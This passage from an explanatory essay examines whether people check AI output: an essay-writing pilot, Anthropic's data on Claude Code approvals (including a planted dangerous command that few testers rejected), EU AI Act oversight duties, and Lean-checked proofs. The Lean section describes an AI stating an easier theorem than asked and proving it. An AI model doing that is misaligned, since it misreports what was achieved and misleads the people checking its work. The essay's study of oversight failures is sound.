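The trial shows that people can be made to plan more, but nobody counted factual errors in the briefs, so it doesn't show that they verify more. Although the best briefs earned a bonus, 40 per cent of all participants left even the planning to the AI, copying the wording of the task into at least one of their prompts for the second brief.

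### Limiting what students could ask

A small pilot study of essay writing comes closest to measuring whether people use AI for polishing. In Christenson, de Langis and colleagues' *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), 24 college students wrote a short essay on whether students should choose subjects that interest them over those that lead to jobs. Eight had no AI, eight could send a chatbot up to three prompts, and eight could send as many as they liked.

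The students with unlimited access used 36% of their prompts for minor revisions such as rephrasing a sentence or finding a synonym. Those with limited access used 20% for minor revisions and 35% for major ones. Christenson and colleagues conclude that the limit pushed students towards more important changes.

The percentages cover very few prompts. The unlimited group sent 36 prompts, or 4.5 per student, and about 13 of them were for minor revisions. The limited group sent about 20, 4 of them for minor revisions. That leaves about 23 prompts for everything else in the unlimited group and 16 in the limited group. So the students with unlimited access also asked for more of other kinds of help, and the extra polishing didn't necessarily replace anything.

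As well as a limit on prompts, the limited group's chatbot had instructions to keep its answers short, give only general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas. A student who can't get a rewritten sentence from a chatbot has less reason to ask for one. The categories also don't cleanly separate presentation from content, because "major revisions" included fixing grammar and changing the style as well as rewriting the essay.

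Average grades were 88% to 89% in all three groups. Students with unlimited access took 30 minutes, compared with 28 for those with limited access and 22.5 for those without AI. Five of the eight students with limited access said they would submit the essay as their own work, but only two of the eight with unlimited access said so. The pilot is too small to detect anything but very large effects on quality, and an opinion essay contains few facts to check. The pilot mainly provides a reason to run a larger trial that varies only the number of prompts.

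### Approving what agents do

Coding agents can run commands, delete files and send data to other computers. By default, a tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each action. Being asked gives people a chance to check, but they often don't.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. When Claude presented a plan instead of a single command, they rejected 39%. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in words the user can compare with what they wanted, whereas a command may mean little without its context. People also see far fewer plans, so each one gets more attention. Some users may have rejected a plan because they had thought of a better idea.

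The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't prove that they are careless. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of the requests. Someone who rejects 3% at random would have the same approval rate as Claude Code's users, and would have an 86% chance of approving all five dangerous ones.

To measure vigilance, Anthropic changed the text of one request partway through a coding session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

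The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing most approval requests with an automated check. Still, the test setting alone is unlikely to explain such a low catch rate for clearly dangerous commands. The rate also fell over a session, which suggests that people stop reading requests after approving dozens of harmless ones.

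About 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests for individual actions or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving every step and instead intervening when something goes wrong. That may be right, since someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt. But only 32% of interruptions were to supply technical context or a correction, the most common reason. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who are still using the tool after 750 sessions may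 also differ from those who gave up after ten.

Fewer interruptions are even harder to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This looks like justified trust, but inattention could produce a similar fall. Suppose a user steps in whenever they notice a mistake. Interventions would fall from five to three if the agent made six mistakes instead of ten and the user still noticed half of them, or if the agent still made ten and the user noticed only 30%. We can't distinguish these cases without counting the agent's mistakes.

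When AI agents worked through Anthropic's service for developers, 87% of their actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because approving every step of a long task is impractical.

Companies' statements about human involvement can be just as ambiguous. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google says human developers review that code. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Steering a change can mean typing one instruction or spending an afternoon correcting it. The figure shows that people still direct most of the work, but the records of code review make clear that someone can direct a change without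 reading it closely.

### What European law asks of overseers

For some AI systems, the ability to check will become a legal requirement. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

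- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as lifts. An amendment postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

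Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In the experiments on code, telling people that an AI had written the code didn't reliably make them catch more errors. An overseer can know about the bias and still approve the fiftieth request without reading it. The article also doesn't specify what share of errors a competent overseer should catch. A company could measure what share its overseers do catch by planting errors, as Anthropic did with its testers, and compare an overseer's first hour with their sixth.

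The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each noticed half of the false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, a quarter would get past both. The real share would probably be higher, since a close lookalike is likely to fool both people.

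Most of the work described so far falls outside Article 14. Producing a consultant's report or a shop's returns page is not normally a high-risk use of AI, so whether anyone checks the result depends on the employer, the client and the person who made it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can hand one part of checking almost entirely to a machine. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions and a few basic axioms, so fluent prose and a confident tone make no difference. If an AI writes a 10,000-line proof and Lean accepts it, nobody has to read every line to know that the conclusion follows.

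People still have to read the statement, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong one. Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 101 and 103. This is the twin prime conjecture, a famously hard problem. The AI writes the statement like this and then proves it:

```lean
theorem twin_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p > N ∧ p ≠ q ∧ q - p ≤ 2
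```

In words, for any number N there are two different primes, p and q, where p is larger than N and q minus p is at most 2. That sounds right, but it amounts only to the claim that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from zero upwards, so Lean gives 0 whenever a subtraction would go below zero. If N is 100, p can be 101 and q can be 2, because Lean works out 2 − 101 as 0, which is less than 2.

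The error is in a single line, but only someone who knows how Lean subtracts is likely to see it. Trying a few numbers would help reveal it. People should also recheck the statement when a very hard problem has a very short proof.

Even when a computer has checked an AI proof, experts still have to judge whether it proves the right thing. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. A computer could confirm the steps, but not whether the formal definitions describe the theory that physicists mean, or whether the result answers the half of the problem it is supposed to answer.

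A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* by Douglas, Gross and colleagues, also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof rests on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether it credits its sources, so someone has to know the earlier papers well enough to recognise their ideas in the proof.

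Credit was already an issue with an earlier result, OpenAI's solution of another Millennium Prize problem. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone but raises questions about authorship and credit. The paper presenting it names OpenAI as its author, although it acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together.

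Programmers can use the same approach to prove that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Unlike a set of tests, such a proof covers every possible input. But it would not have caught the error in the shop's returns function, which counted 30 days from the order instead of the delivery, if the AI had also written that misreading into the description. The function would have matched the description and still given every customer the wrong deadline. Someone would still have to compare the description with the shop's promise, but that means reading one sentence rather than the whole program.
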